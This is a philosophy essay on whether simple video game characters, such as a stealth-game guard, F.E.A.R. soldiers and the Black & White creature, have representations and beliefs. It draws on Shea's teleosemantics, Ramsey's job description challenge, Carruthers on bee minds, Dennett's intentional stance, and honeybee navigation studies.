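According to Shea, a component represents the condition whose correlation with it directly explains how the system performs its task. For example, certain cells in a frog's eye respond to little black moving things. This correlation helps explain how the frog gets fed, but only given the further fact that little black things are often flies. The cells' correlation with flying food explains the frog's success without that extra step, so Shea takes it to determine what the cells represent.

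The same reasoning applies to the guard. The record correlates with where the guard last saw the intruder, but that correlation helps the guard catch him only because people often stay where they have just hidden. The record's correlation with where the intruder is now explains the guard's success directly.

As a rough test, Shea also asks which correlation would help the system most if it were stronger. Suppose that in 60 of 100 chases the intruder is still at the recorded tile when the guard arrives, so the guard catches him 60 times. The record already matches the place of the last sighting in all 100 chases, so that correlation cannot get stronger. If a programmer made the record match the intruder's present position in 80 chases, the guard would catch him 20 more times. The test therefore favours his present position as the content, and the guard at the empty tile has made a mistake.

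This verdict depends on what the guard's task is. A designer may want the guard to search the last place it saw the intruder so that the intruder can slip away. If that is the guard's task, it has done its job at second 10, and the record of the last sighting is still true. The same code fits both descriptions of the task. A designer may also have both aims, since the game would be dull if guards never caught anyone.

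Other parts of the program provide some evidence that the record means "he is there" rather than "he was there". The controller lowers the confidence assigned to the record as time passes and deletes the record when the tile turns out to be empty. These steps would make little sense if the record meant only that the guard had last seen the intruder there, because neither the passage of time nor an empty tile is evidence against that. A programmer might still delete a true record because it was no longer useful, but on balance the code fits "he is there" better, so tracking theorists have reason to call the search an error.

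### Where the function comes from

These verdicts on the guard's mistake all assume that the record or the guard has a function. The guard's functions seem to come from its designers, which tracking theorists allow. Dretske holds that map symbols get their meaning in this way. Millikan thinks artefacts have functions derived from their makers' intentions. Shea counts intentional design as a source of task functions, and adds that a database can represent something simply because its programmer intends it to.

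But Shea does not use design to explain where content originally comes from, because a designer's intentions already have content and the explanation would be circular. If design is the guard's only source of functions, Shea would class its content as derived. Searle and others argue that any content a program has is derived.

Selection is another possible source of functions for the guard, but an uncertain one. Guards do not reproduce, but programmers copy code that worked well in earlier games, and Shea's account of selection includes traits that people pass on culturally. Search routines may have survived because of what they did in those games, but if so, it was probably because players enjoyed the games, and it is not obvious that this gives a routine the function of catching intruders. Programmers also choose what to copy with their own purposes in mind. Surviving longer would not give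 the guard functions, because Shea's definition restricts that source to organisms.

Learning is a more promising source of functions. Shea describes a child who learns to clap because it makes her parent smile. Making the parent smile becomes a function of her clapping, whatever her evolutionary history, and this can happen quickly. The animal in *Black & White* also learns from feedback, and no programmer decides whether a particular player's creature will leave villagers alone. By Shea's standards, the creature could have acquired a function of its own. The warehouse guard cannot do this, because nothing that happens in one search affects how it conducts the next.

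The creature's independence is limited, though. The program sorts its meals using properties that programmers supplied, such as whether the food was human. The creature learns that eating humans has bad results, but it doesn't learn to tell humans from cows.

The best-known objection to basing content on history is Donald Davidson's story of the swampman. Lightning strikes a swamp and, by chance, produces a perfect copy of Davidson that answers questions as thoughtfully as he would. *What really lives in the swamp* presents the objection as an argument that teleosemantics must be wrong, because the copy seems to have representations but has no history of selection.

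Millikan replies that species membership depends on descent, so the copy is not a member of *Homo sapiens*, and anything we infer about it from what we know of humans could be right only by luck. Shea finds this incomplete. We can safely infer that the copy would fall if it stepped off a cliff, so Millikan needs to explain why content, unlike falling, depends on descent.

Shea replies that a simple system without a history has no standard of success. He imagines two machines produced by chance, one that always catches passing objects and one that always lets them bounce off the edge of its hand. If all that matters is what each machine reliably does, then the second machine is supposed to miss, and we can't say that only the first is getting it right. He accepts that neither machine has states with content at first. Once a machine begins to learn from what happens to it, some outcomes become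 successes and others failures. He leaves open whether a copy of a whole human being, who might be conscious, would have thoughts from the start.

Suppose that a failing disk scrambles its data and happens to produce a working copy of the guard's program. When the copied guard sees an intruder, its record carries the same information as the original's, and its grid matches the floor just as well. It walks to the same empty tile. According to Shea, it would not be making a mistake, because nothing has given it the function of catching anyone. A swampman, a chance copy of a person, would soon acquire functions by learning, but this guard can't learn, so it never would, however many intruders it chased. A chance copy of the *Black & White* creature could acquire some, because it can learn from being slapped.

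Sebastián (2017), in *Functions and mental representation*, takes the swampman problem as a reason to prefer functions that do not depend on history. If the guard had such a function, its record could have content regardless of what its designers intended. But suppose a fault makes the guard search three tiles east of wherever it sees someone. If its function depends only on what it reliably does now, searching there could be its function, and the guard would not be malfunctioning. A defender of functions without history would need some other way to count this as a malfunction. How the guard works does not obviously provide one, since the guard has no needs that a failed search would leave unmet.

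### Whether the record does a representing job

Some philosophers doubt that a theory of content has anything to explain here. William Ramsey argues that we should first ask whether a state is working as a representation. Hegarty sets out Ramsey's "job description challenge" in *Minds, Materialism and Mental Representation*. Someone who calls a state a representation must identify a role that justifies the name, and what the state is about must be relevant to how the system uses it. If we can explain the behaviour equally well without the word "representation", the state was not working as one.

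Ramsey thinks that many of the supposed representations in cognitive science are like a rifle's firing pin. The pin moves when someone pulls the trigger, and its movement fires the bullet. It correlates reliably with the trigger, and its designer gave it a function. But it just passes a cause along, and we can explain the shot without saying that the pin represents the trigger. Ramsey is more favourable to models and maps, which a system can use as stand-ins for things it is not currently in contact with.

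Applied to the five game designs, his test gives mixed results:

| Character | What the program uses | Does it pass? |
|---|---|---|
| *Pac-Man* ghost | Pac-Man's current tile | No |
| Warehouse guard | The tile of the last sighting | Only with a separate stored map |
| *F.E.A.R.* soldier | A list of conditions that the planner uses to try out actions | Yes |
| Duncan the terrier | A grid of probabilities | Yes |
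| *Black & White* creature | Questions that predict feedback | Probably not |

The ghost's program uses Pac-Man's tile while he is on it, so nothing has to stand in for him. The guard's record lasts after the intruder has gone, but that isn't enough to make it represent him. A slow fuse also preserves the effect of a match for a while without representing the match. The case for content is stronger if the controller treats the record as a location on a stored map and uses it to work out a route, because the record's place on the map then explains how the guard gets to the crates.

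The soldier's planner works through actions the soldier has not taken. It marks the target as dead while the target is still alive, and uses the result to choose between plans. This is hard to explain without mentioning what the items on the planner's list stand for. Duncan is a clearer case because his grid lets the program work out where a hidden sheep might have gone, and we can follow each step from the grid to his search.

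The creature is the most doubtful case. Its program stores what it has learned as a set of questions, but a sceptic could say that the slaps have only changed what it tends to eat. Ramsey is wary of counting a change in a system's dispositions as a representation. If he is right, the creature has a stronger claim than Duncan to having functions of its own, but a weaker claim to using representations. None of the five clearly has both, though a character that learned by trial and error to find its way with a stored map might.

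Hegarty thinks Ramsey's demand rules out much more. He argues that only representations belonging to a whole person can meet it, and that parts of a brain or a program cannot. This would exclude even Duncan's grid, and also the rat's place cells, although the place cells seem to do the sort of job Ramsey is asking for.

### Whether tracking ever adds up to content

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin argue in *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013) that tracking does not give a state content, because covariation, in which one thing changes along with another, is not content. A tree gains rings as it ages, but the rings are not true or false. Hutto and Myin think that simple animals can respond to things in their surroundings, and be directed towards them, without representing them as being any particular way. They think content comes later, with language and other shared practices. On this view, the guard's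 record would covary with the intruder's position and guide the guard without being true or false.

Dretske agrees that covariation is not enough, since he denies that information can be false, so he adds a function. Hutto and Myin reply that a function determines when a response succeeds or fails, but not what a state represents as true. A heart has the function of pumping blood, and can fail to do so without representing anything.

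Defenders of tracking theories can answer that the guard, unlike a heart, performs its function by storing a map and calculating with it. Duncan looks behind the second wall because his grid reflects both where he saw the sheep and where he has since failed to find it. If the grid puts most of the probability in the wrong place, he goes to the wrong place, and we can explain why by comparing the grid with where the sheep actually is. This is at least very similar to explaining someone's wrong turn by an error in their map.

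Neuroscientists rely on explanations of the same kind. In one method that Shea describes, people repeatedly choose between pictures whose chances of bringing a reward change during the experiment. Researchers list the calculations that could produce those choices, each of which requires certain quantities, such as the reward a person expects and how far the actual reward differs from it. They then look for brain areas whose activity rises and falls with these quantities from choice to choice, and compare how well the calculations fit. Shea argues that they are in effect looking for the correlations that his theory treats as content. If such explanations work, we have some reason to believe in the representations they include.

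Salay (2021), in *How Reductive Analyses Are Confused and How to Fix Them*, objects that Shea assumes representations are real and makes them look indispensable by comparing them only with very detailed descriptions of causes and effects. Some scientists instead explain behaviour with equations that describe how a body and its surroundings change together, without mentioning representations. Salay also notes that a brain state could lose its supposed content and still have the same effects. The guard's record seems to support this, since the guard walks to (3, 15) whether a programmer typed in the location or an intruder was there.

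Suppose one guard saw the intruder from the gate, another heard him from the stairs, and a third received his position from a colleague. Different parts of the program ran for each guard, and they take different routes, but they all go to the crates. To explain where they go, we only need to say that each has (12, 7) as its destination. To explain why going there often lets them catch the intruder, and why it fails this time, we also have to mention how (12, 7) is related to him. Salay could mention that relation too, without calling it content. Shea would say that, at least in simple systems, content is a relation that explains success and failure in this way. He admits that talk of content adds little for his toy robot, because the robot copes with so few situations, and the guard copes with only a few more.

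## The view that a belief and desire architecture is enough for a simple mind

A fuel gauge may well carry content about the fuel in a tank, but hardly anyone thinks the gauge has beliefs. So even if the guard's record is about the intruder, it may not be a belief. Functionalists say a state is a belief because of the role it plays alongside perception, desires and action.

Suppose a woman believes it is raining. She takes an umbrella if she wants to stay dry, but leaves it at home if she wants to cool off. Her belief has typical causes, such as the sound of rain on the window, but it leads to a particular action only when combined with a desire. For a functionalist, whatever plays this role is the belief, whether it consists of neurons or transistors, just as a heart valve can be tissue or plastic. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds* lists this approach, which it calls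 common-sense functionalism, as one of four prominent arguments for thought in animals.

The simplest version of the warehouse guard does not have much of a belief by this standard. Its controller uses the record only to send the guard to the recorded tile. The rule that sends it there is the only thing in the program that corresponds to wanting to catch the intruder.

But suppose a programmer adds a stored goal that can change. The guard is at (7, 7) and its record of the intruder's position is (12, 7). If the goal is to catch the intruder, the guard walks east. If the guard is badly hurt and the goal is to keep away from him, it walks west. If the goal is to raise the alarm, it walks to a telephone and passes (12, 7) on to the other guards. The same record now contributes to three different actions, so it begins to look like a belief.

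### What Carruthers requires

Carruthers (2004), in *On Being Simple Minded*, argues that ants and bees have minds because they have an arrangement of this kind. His conditions are roughly these:

- The creature perceives things, and its perceptions inform its beliefs.
- Its belief states and desire states are really distinct. Beliefs guide what it does, and desires motivate it.
- These states are discrete items with a structure that reflects their contents.
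- Beliefs and desires interact in ways that depend on that structure, and together they select one action from several that the creature could perform.

Carruthers's conditions concern a creature's inner workings. He does not think it is enough that an observer could usefully describe the creature as having beliefs and desires.

Carruthers does not require a simple mind to have language, an appreciation of reasons, or consciousness. Donald Davidson had argued that animals cannot have thoughts because we cannot state those thoughts without using concepts the animals lack. An ape fishing for termites may not distinguish termites from ants, so saying "she believes that the mound contains termites" seems to credit her with a concept she may lack. Carruthers replies that we can describe her belief from the outside, by saying that she believes, of the termites in that mound, that they are there.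 Similarly, we could say that a video game guard believes, of the intruder, that he is behind the crates, without supposing that the guard has our concept of an intruder.

The conditions still exclude a lot of clever-looking behaviour. The Australian digger wasp builds a tower three times her own length over her burrow, then adds a bell-shaped top that keeps out parasites. If the tower gets buried while she is building it, she builds it higher, but if this happens after she has started on the bell, she carries on, and the bell ends up half on the ground and useless. When someone drills a small hole in the neck of the tower, she builds a second tower and bell on top of the hole. Carruthers concludes that she has a series of routines, each with a rule for when to stop, and no idea what they are for.

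Being able to switch between routines is not enough either. Some male crickets sing to attract mates, while others wait silently near a singer and try to intercept the females. A silent male may start singing if the singers nearby disappear. Carruthers accepts that something in the cricket uses information about the cricket's condition and rivals to select a strategy, but he does not count this as acting on beliefs and desires. Many game enemies also only select routines, as when a finite state machine switches a character from patrolling to searching because the character hears a noise.

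### What the bees do

Honeybees seem to do more than this. They track their position by dead reckoning, adding up the direction and distance of each stretch of a flight. They dance in a figure of eight on a vertical surface in the dark hive. The angle between the middle run and the vertical gives the direction of the food relative to the sun, and the number of waggles gives the distance. At midday in the northern hemisphere, a run 30 degrees to the right of vertical means the food is 30 degrees west of south.

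Carruthers's main argument is that a bee can use the same piece of information for different goals:

| | Bee at the hive | Bee at the flowers |
|---|---|---|
| Belief about the food | Nectar is 200 metres north of the hive | Nectar is 200 metres north of the hive |
| Belief about its own position | Here is the hive | Here is the nectar |
| Desire | Nectar | The hive |
| Action | Fly 200 metres north | Fly 200 metres south |

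He notes that the bee at the flowers may need a further premise, that the hive is 200 metres south of the nectar. With or without this premise, the bee's action depends on how the parts of its beliefs and desire fit together.

A sceptic could say that the taste of nectar on a dancing bee just triggers a routine for flying wherever the dance indicates. Carruthers answers that bees ignore dances even for rich food if it is too far away, so they must combine information about value and distance before deciding. This answer is weaker than it seems, because the cricket also combines several kinds of information and Carruthers denies that this gives it beliefs. The flexible use of one stored direction for several goals is better evidence that bees have beliefs.

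Carruthers also considers whether bees might have a separate system for each task, such as scouting, returning to the hive, and flying to a place indicated by a dance. He finds this wildly implausible, because bees would need at least five such systems, each repeating much the same demanding calculations of direction and distance. The same design is plausible for a program, because a programmer can easily copy a calculation into five routines. A character could therefore behave as flexibly as a bee without any shared store of beliefs.

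### The dispute over bee maps

Carruthers mentions some evidence on whether bees have mental maps. He cites a claim that bees ignored dances indicating a rich feeder on a boat in the middle of a lake, but were more willing to fly out as the boat approached the far shore. He also reports that other researchers could not directly replicate one of the early map experiments, in which bees carried to a new place flew straight to a familiar feeder.

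*Unpacking the navigation toolbox*, a 2024 review, says most investigators agree that a map must place at least several locations on a single coordinate system, so that the animal can work out a path between any two of them. A bee that only remembered how to get home from certain landmarks would not have a map in this sense.

In one later experiment, researchers anaesthetised bees for six hours to shift their internal clocks, which should make them misjudge directions from the sun. The bees set off in the wrong direction but got home as well as the others, and the researchers said this proved that bees use a map. Cheung, Collett and colleagues (2014) disagreed in *Still no convincing evidence for cognitive map use by honeybees*. They reconstructed the skyline at the site and found that a bee could work out the direction home by comparing what it saw with a remembered view. Menzel (2023),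 who took part in the experiment, defends the map interpretation in *Navigation and dance communication in honeybees*, replying that the skyline varied too little for a bee's eyes to use.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Honey bees infer source location from the dances of returning foragers*, tested bees that had watched a dance for a feeder 384 metres from the hive but had never found food there. The researchers caught the bees as they left the hive, released them at one of five distant places and tracked them by radar. The bees first flew in roughly the direction the dance indicated. Many then came closer to the real feeder, with the share ranging from 17 per cent at one release site to 94 per cent at another. If they had learned only the direction, they should have searched around the place where it took them.

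Wang, Mach and colleagues (2025) report in *Waggle-dance-recruited honeybees expect landscape structures* that recruited bees also expect to see landmarks from the dancer's route. The dancers had flown along a gravel road. Bees released beside a similar road searched along it much as the dancers had flown, while bees released on grass 185 metres away mostly searched close to where they started. The dance doesn't include a road, so the bees would have had to remember it. Menzel was a co-author of both studies, and other groups have explained some flexible navigation with simpler mechanisms. In *Honeybees express foodward flight vectors after a detour* (Hadjitofi, Messerich and colleagues, 2025), bees flew through a tunnel that took them off course and turned towards the food when they came out. Dead reckoning and a stored direction and distance would explain this.

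Carruthers's view doesn't depend on whether bees have maps. He says that even without maps, they store directions and distances and combine them with their goals. Patel, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel vector memories in the brain of a bee*, call insect maps "highly contentious", but they found that bumblebees store several such directions in long-term memory and use them to get home from a familiar place. A more serious threat to Carruthers's view is that bees may steer by matching what they see to remembered views. If that explained most of their navigation, a bee might have only a routine for each destination. The detour results make this less likely.

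### From the bee to the soldier

Carruthers doesn't discuss game characters, but someone could use his conditions to argue from bees to the soldiers in *F.E.A.R.*:

1. If a bee has a simple mind, this is because its inner states meet Carruthers's conditions.
2. The conditions concern only how states are organised and what they do, so anything that meets them has a simple mind, whatever its material or origin.
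3. A soldier's inner states meet the conditions.
4. So if a bee has a simple mind, a soldier has one too.

Someone could reject premise 1 by saying that a bee has a mind because it is alive or conscious. Carruthers can't say this, because he thinks a creature can have beliefs without consciousness and doubts that bees are conscious. Others deny that bees have thoughts. In *Do honeybees have concepts?*, Aguilera Dreyse (2011) argues that bees' states fail two tests for concepts, one of which is that a thinker can freely recombine them. Carruthers had already argued in *Invertebrate Minds* that free recombination comes from the human capacity for creative supposition rather than from thinking as such. If Aguilera Dreyse is right, the conclusion could still be true, because it is conditional on bees having minds, but it would give no reason to think that the soldier has one.

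A functionalist can readily accept premise 2's claim about material, but its claim about origin is harder to defend. Carruthers requires that the structure of a state reflect its content, so he assumes that the state has content. If content depends on natural selection or learning, a soldier could have the right organisation and still lack beliefs, because its states would not be about anything. It could also lack beliefs if all its content came from the programmers. The argument therefore needs a theory of content as well as an account of the architecture.

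Premise 3 is the easiest to check, because we can read the soldier's architecture in its code instead of inferring it from radar tracks. The soldier's sensors supply its stored facts, as the first condition requires. Its goals compete, and the planner tries to satisfy the one with the highest priority. The stored facts and the goals are distinct, since finding out that a door is blocked changes the soldier's route without changing its goals. They are also discrete, because a programmer could delete the record of the door without changing anything else.

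The condition about structure is less clear. Tomasik quotes a small planning problem that shows what it involves. An NPC is in a town and has the goal of being at a castle. The program stores three facts and a goal:

```
fact:  at npc town
fact:  border town field
fact:  border field castle
goal:  at npc castle
```

A planner can find the route through the field because "field" occurs in both facts about borders. If someone changed it to "meadow" in one of them, the planner would find no route. So how these items interact depends on their parts. The example also shows the difference between a belief and a desire. The words "at npc castle" describe a goal at the start and a fact once the NPC arrives.

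The planner in *F.E.A.R.* uses a cruder format. It treats "target is dead" as a single item on a fixed list, with a value attached, and doesn't separate the target from the property of being dead. The soldier's working memory is more structured, with slots for the position, the object and the time, and the route-finder uses some of that information. So the soldier may meet the condition if we count the whole program, but it's doubtful that the planner alone does. A character that used the town-and-castle planner, with senses to supply the facts, would be a better candidate.

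The soldier does better than the bee on another measure. The psychologist Anthony Dickinson thinks only creatures that understand what their actions cause have beliefs and desires. He and his colleagues found that rats press a lever less as the link between pressing and getting food weakens. Carruthers rejects Dickinson's requirement, because a bird flying to its hidden seeds need not think that flying will cause it to get there. The soldier's planner does store the effects of actions, such as that attacking makes the target dead. But a programmer supplied this information, and the soldier, unlike the rat, never revises it.

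### Whether the difference is one of degree

Tomasik reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. He says game characters differ from animals in degree rather than kind, because both are complicated arrangements of simple physical operations, though animals are far more complex.

Tomasik's general claim about physical operations is not enough to show that a soldier has beliefs. Differences of degree can separate things that have a property from things that lack it. A man can go bald one hair at a time, but a man with a full head of hair is not slightly bald. Carruthers also thinks that wasps and bees are physical mechanisms, but he thinks the digger wasp's tower-building gives us no reason to credit her with beliefs, because of how its parts are organised. Tomasik would need to say which kind of organisation matters for belief and show that the soldier has some of it. The planning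 example does this better than the general claim.

Tomasik makes a separate claim about sentience, the capacity to have experiences. He says that if human sentience is a boulder, that of present-day game characters might be a grain of sand. He finds faint traces of it in programs that check their own variables, share information between their parts, and choose among possible actions to achieve a goal. Choosing actions for a goal is also part of Carruthers's architecture, so the same code counts as evidence for both claims, though Carruthers would say it supports only the one about belief. A functionalist about belief can accept that a game soldier believes the player is in the office and deny that the soldier has any experiences.

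### What the names in the code show

Programmers often name parts of a program after mental states, and the soldiers' working memory includes a type of record called a desire. The computer scientist Drew McDermott called such names "wishful mnemonics" in a 1976 essay, *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*. He suggested that a researcher who has named a routine "UNDERSTAND" should rename it "G0034" and see whether anyone still believes it understands anything. Tomasik similarly warns that labeling a state in a state machine "hungry" can make a few if-then rules seem more complex than they are.

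Functionalists can agree with McDermott, because they don't rely on the names. If someone replaced every name in the soldier's code with a random string, the soldier would behave as before. A patient reader could still find one group of values that changes when the soldier sees or hears something, and another that determines the goals of its plans. And if the records called desires made no difference to what the soldier tried to achieve, a functionalist would say they were not desires.

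The renaming does pose a problem for anyone who considers only the planner. A warehouse robot could use an identical planner, with "target is dead" replaced by "parcel is delivered". The reader would have to trace an item's connections to the soldier's sensors and weapons to find out that it concerns a target. Functionalists normally include those connections in a state's role.

### Whether bees have more, and whether the conditions ask too little

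One objection is that bees might have beliefs while video game soldiers lack them because the bees' states are richer. A scout looking for a new nest assesses a cavity's volume, shape, dampness and draughts, its height above the ground and its distance, and may inspect other scouts' finds before dancing again. But the number of possible states alone doesn't support this objection. Carruthers credits bees with a few dozen types of desire and a few thousand types of belief, while a soldier's record of the player's position could have ten thousand values in a level with ten thousand tiles.

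A better version says that a belief needs connections with many other beliefs. *Animal Mind and Animal Ethics* calls it plausible that having one state with content requires having many others, because its content comes from its logical relations to them. A person who believes that someone is dead will also believe that he won't get up again or answer questions. For the soldier, "target is dead" mostly means that the planner can stop looking for ways to attack.

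A functionalist can reply, as Carruthers does about the ape, that we may describe a belief from the outside without claiming that the creature shares our concepts. This reply works well for a record of the player's location, which the soldier can use to aim, find a route or take cover, but less well for "target is dead". The soldier does so little with that record that "target needs no further shooting" would describe it equally well.

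The other worry is that too many things meet the conditions. Calvo Garzón, in *On the Cognitive Architecture of Insects and Other Information-Processing Systems*, argues that if ants and bees have minds for Carruthers's reasons, then plants have them too. He takes this as a reason to reject the view, and blames the notion of cognitive architecture behind it. A functionalist could answer that responding usefully to one's surroundings is not enough to meet the conditions. A shoot that grows towards light would not meet them unless it had stored information that it could use for different goals. The *Pac-Man* ghost and the simplest warehouse guard also fail to meet them.

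Still, the guard with three goals needs only a few more lines of code than the one with none, and it is surprising that so small a change could determine whether a character has beliefs. Functionalists could raise the standard by requiring a character to learn new goals, but Carruthers thinks unlearned goals are enough for bees, and the *Black & White* creature already learns which foods to want. They could instead accept that very simple beliefs are easy to build, just as a cheap camera can form an image even though eyes took a long time to evolve.

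## The view that a character has beliefs if treating it as a believer predicts it well

Daniel Dennett (1981) argues in *True Believers* that if we can reliably predict what something does by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, then it really has beliefs. Whether it also has a separate inner state for each belief is a further question. Carruthers, by contrast, does not think a creature has beliefs just because an observer could usefully describe it as having them.

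### Three ways to predict the guard

Dennett distinguishes three strategies for predicting what something will do. Someone who takes the *physical stance* works from the thing's physical make-up and the laws of physics, as a cook does roughly when predicting what will happen to a pot on a hot burner. Someone who takes the *design stance* ignores the physical details and assumes the thing will work as designed. People can tell when an alarm clock will ring, for example, without knowing whether it has a spring or a battery. Someone who takes the *intentional stance* works out what a rational agent in the thing's position ought to believe and want, and predicts that it will act accordingly.

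Dennett's main rule for working out what something believes is to credit it with every truth that matters to its interests and that its experience has made available. A false belief needs a special explanation, which usually starts from true beliefs. For example, the warehouse guard saw the intruder duck behind the crates and has not seen him leave, so it ought to believe that he is still there, even if he has gone.

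All three of Dennett's stances work on this guard, though he did not write about game guards. The table shows what someone could predict at second 0, when the intruder ducks.

| Stance | What the observer needs to know | What she can predict | When she goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | The state of every circuit in the computer | Everything on the screen, even if a chip is faulty | Never in principle, but nobody could do the calculation |
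| Design | The controller's code | The guard reaches the crates at second 10, searches, deletes its record and goes back on patrol | When the hardware fails |
| Intentional | What the guard has seen, and what guards are for | The guard goes to the crates and searches there | When the guard does something irrational |

The intentional stance takes by far the least effort, since a player can use it without ever having seen the code. But it lets her predict only the first part of the guard's behaviour. A rational agent who wanted to catch the intruder would look somewhere else after finding the space behind the crates empty, but the guard does not. She also would not expect the guard to give up partway through a long walk. Someone who had read the code would predict both behaviours.

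In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) describes this as a trade-off. Predictions are most accurate from the physical stance, less accurate from the design stance and least accurate from the intentional stance, but the more accurate methods take more work and are harder to reuse on other systems. The player can use her method on guards in other games, while the reader of the code has to start again with each new program.

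### McCarthy's thermostat

If this is all it takes to have beliefs, a thermostat may have some too. The computer scientist John McCarthy accepted this conclusion. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he argued that ascribing beliefs and wants to a machine is sometimes correct, if we do it conservatively, and sometimes necessary for expressing what we know about the machine's state. He considered an ascription legitimate when it gives the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps someone predict, repair or improve the machine.

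McCarthy ascribes three possible beliefs to a thermostat: that the room is too hot, that it is too cold, and that it is all right. In a draft, McCarthy (1983) admitted that nobody needs to ascribe these beliefs to understand a thermostat, but replied that leaving out the easy cases would be like starting the number system at two because people with one thing or nothing have no need to count. Mathematicians found that the system works better with zero and one. In another draft, McCarthy recommended ascribing mental qualities one at a time, where each is useful, instead of first deciding whether a machine has a mind.

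Talking about the guard's beliefs can be useful when debugging. Suppose a tester reports that the guard still thinks the intruder is behind the crates, even though the intruder has just walked past the guard in full view. The programmer will know to check whether the sight test is updating the record.

Dennett credits the thermostat with about half a dozen beliefs, including some about whether the boiler is on. But he thinks "the room is too cold" is too specific a content for any of them, because the same device could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train. At most, it believes that some *A* is too *F*. He then imagines giving it an eye that can recognise shivering people, enough geography to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to shop around for fuel. With each addition it becomes harder to use the device for anything but heating a room. Its states become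 more definitely about heat, but there is no point at which it suddenly starts to represent the world.

The basic warehouse guard would be near the bottom of this scale, because its controller could, with hardly any changes, steer a cleaning robot to the last place it detected a spill. The soldier in *F.E.A.R.* responds to noises, wounds, cover and blocked doors, so its controller would be harder to reuse for another task, and the soldier's states are more definitely about an enemy.

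### Whether the stance is any use on a short program

Dennett needs a way to stop everything from counting as a believer. He considers a lectern that supposedly believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. Treating it as a believer correctly predicts that it will not move. He excludes the lectern because we already knew what it would do and made up the beliefs to fit.

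Dennett cannot deny that the guard has beliefs just because someone who has read its code already knows what it will do. The guard would then have beliefs for the player but not for the programmer, and he finds that kind of result intolerable. We choose whether to take the intentional stance, but he thinks whether it would work is an objective fact.

Dennett defends this with an example from Robert Nozick. Suppose some Martians are such good physicists that they can predict every human movement from the particles involved. They would not need to think of us as having beliefs, but Dennett says we would still have them, and the Martians would be missing something. A stockbroker can order 500 shares of General Motors by phone with any of countless different finger movements and sounds, all with much the same effect on the market. A description of the physics of one call leaves out what all these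 calls have in common.

*Real Patterns* gives a general test for whether data contain a real pattern, which is that some description of the data is shorter than a complete list. One of Dennett's examples is a picture made of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety. Listing each dot as black or white takes 900 bits. If nearly all the rows alternate between ten black dots and ten white dots, starting with black, then giving that rule and listing the exceptions takes far fewer.

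A list of the guard's position every second for an hour would have 3,600 entries. We could replace most of it with the guard's patrol route, a list of its sightings, and the rule that it goes where it last saw someone. So the guard's behavior has a real pattern. But we can state the rule without mentioning beliefs, and adding that the guard *thinks* the intruder is there would make it longer without improving the predictions.

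Our ability to read the program is only part of the explanation. Dennett discusses John Conway's Game of Life, which takes place on a grid of cells that are on or off. At each step, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three goes on or stays on, and every other cell goes off or stays off. This rule determines everything that happens, and nothing is hidden. Yet someone could in principle arrange the cells to form a computer that plays chess. Predicting its next move from the rule would mean tracking a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps. Someone who realised that it was playing chess could predict the move by looking for a good one.

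A person can know all the rules of a system and still save a great deal of work by treating it as an agent. With the guard she saves almost nothing, because its rules are easy to read and to run. Talk of belief is more useful across many games. "It searches where it thinks he is" describes guards whose programs have little code in common, much as "he ordered 500 shares" describes many different phone calls.

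Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, proposes a stricter condition. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many sights and smells, and he doubts that any one physiological explanation covers exactly those cases. Their common feature is that the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide it. In a thermostat, however, one mechanism explains every case, just as one stored tile and one walking rule explain every search by the basic guard.

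Kicking a door, climbing through a window and firing from cover are very different movements, but a single planner selects them all. If the planner counts as one mechanism, the condition oddly implies that the soldier would have a better claim to beliefs if its programmer had written a separate routine for each action. Carruthers would say that the planner gives it the better claim, and on this point he seems right.

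### Beliefs that nobody wrote down

On Dennett's view, a system can have a belief without storing anything that corresponds to it. In *Brainstorms*, Dennett (1978) repeats a chess program designer's remark that a rival program thinks it should get its queen out early. This is usually a bad idea because the opponent can attack the queen and force it to keep moving, so the remark helps anyone playing the program predict how the game will go. But nothing in the program corresponds to "I should get my queen out early". The habit results from how its parts work together.

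Carruthers requires beliefs to be discrete states, so he could not count this as a belief. Dennett thinks a system can follow a rule without storing it, just as a bird's wing conforms to the principles of aerodynamics without containing a statement of them.

The best candidate for an unwritten belief in the guard is that intruders stay where they hide. A player who attributes this belief to the guard can hide, crawl away and leave the guard to search the wrong place, and this will work every time. No variable in the program contains the belief, so a programmer could not delete it as she could delete the record. This example is less impressive than the chess case because the belief follows almost immediately from the line of code that makes the recorded tile the guard's destination. The falling confidence value also counts against attributing the belief, since it seems to allow for the intruder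 having moved.

The soldiers in *F.E.A.R.* flank the player only as a side effect of where the cover is. Players might say that the soldiers like to get behind them, but predictions based on this would often be wrong, so by Dennett's standard it hardly counts as a belief.

Dennett also accepts that two different sets of beliefs can fit the same behaviour. In his example, two people interpret a woman called Ella differently, and each wins some bets about what she will do. There may be no deeper fact about which of them is right.

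Two players could disagree about how to interpret the guard. One says it thinks the intruder is behind the crates, and the other says it just wants to check the place where it last saw him. The guard's falling confidence favours the first player. Its return to patrol after searching one empty tile favours the second, because the guard has done its check. Tracking theorists would use the guard's task to decide between them, but Dennett could say that even after both players have read the whole program, no further fact would settle which of them is right.

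### What players see in game characters

Game developers rely on players to take the intentional stance. Pinchbeck (2008) argues in *Trigens Can't Swim* that characters in first-person games seem intelligent largely because the games prompt players to see them that way, and that a few simple tricks can achieve as much as complicated AI. In *Doom* (1993), if a zombie accidentally shoots a monster called an imp, the imp throws a fireball back. A simple rule is enough to produce this behavior, but players see an angry imp. They also learn to get one monster in front of another so that the two will fight.

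Some of what prompts players to attribute mental states to a character has nothing to do with how it makes decisions. In *Far Cry* (2004), players learn that the monsters called Trigens are genetically engineered apes. The Trigens drown in shallow water and normally keep out of it, so players conclude that they are afraid of it. When the player looks at the game's human mercenaries through binoculars, they grumble about the heat and one says he hates bugs, but the conversation is just an audio file.

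Dennett's test gives different results for the Trigens' fear of water and the mercenary's hatred of bugs. A player who thinks Trigens are afraid of water can predict that they will not follow her into it. She can predict nothing from the mercenary's hatred, because it has no effect on what he does. The mercenaries can also be hard to predict as rational agents. If the player lures them into the water, where they cannot use their weapons, they may stay there treading water and shouting while she shoots at them.

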